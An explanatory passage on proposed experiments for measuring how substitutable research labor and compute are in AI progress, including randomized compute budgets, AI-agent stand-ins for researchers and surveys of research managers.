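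### Measuring substitution directly

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute. Randomization would remove the bias that arises because companies buy more compute when it is most useful. A simple design would have four groups: one with the usual resources, one with more labor, one with more compute and one with more of both. If σ is high, extra labor helps almost as much without extra compute as with it. If σ is close to zero, extra labor helps only the group that also gets more compute.

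The experiment would be expensive, so they suggest replacing human labor with AI labor, which would be cheaper and closer to the situation in a takeoff model. The researchers could give AI agents different budgets for thinking and for running experiments, then compare the improvements the agents find. The results might not apply to later systems if the agents waste compute in ways a more capable researcher would not.

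The cheapest proposed test is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The answer for both gives λ, because doubling both inputs doubles R and multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. The other two answers then determine σ and compute's weight. But the managers' estimates would have to be very precise. With λ at 1 and equal weights, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 38 percent if σ is 0.7 and by 47 percent if it is 2.58. Asking about a hundredfold increase would separate these cases much better, but managers have no experience with increases that large.

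Ho and Whitfill also favor randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers to see how much innovation each group achieves. They suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. But a test at the largest scale would take as much compute as a frontier training run.
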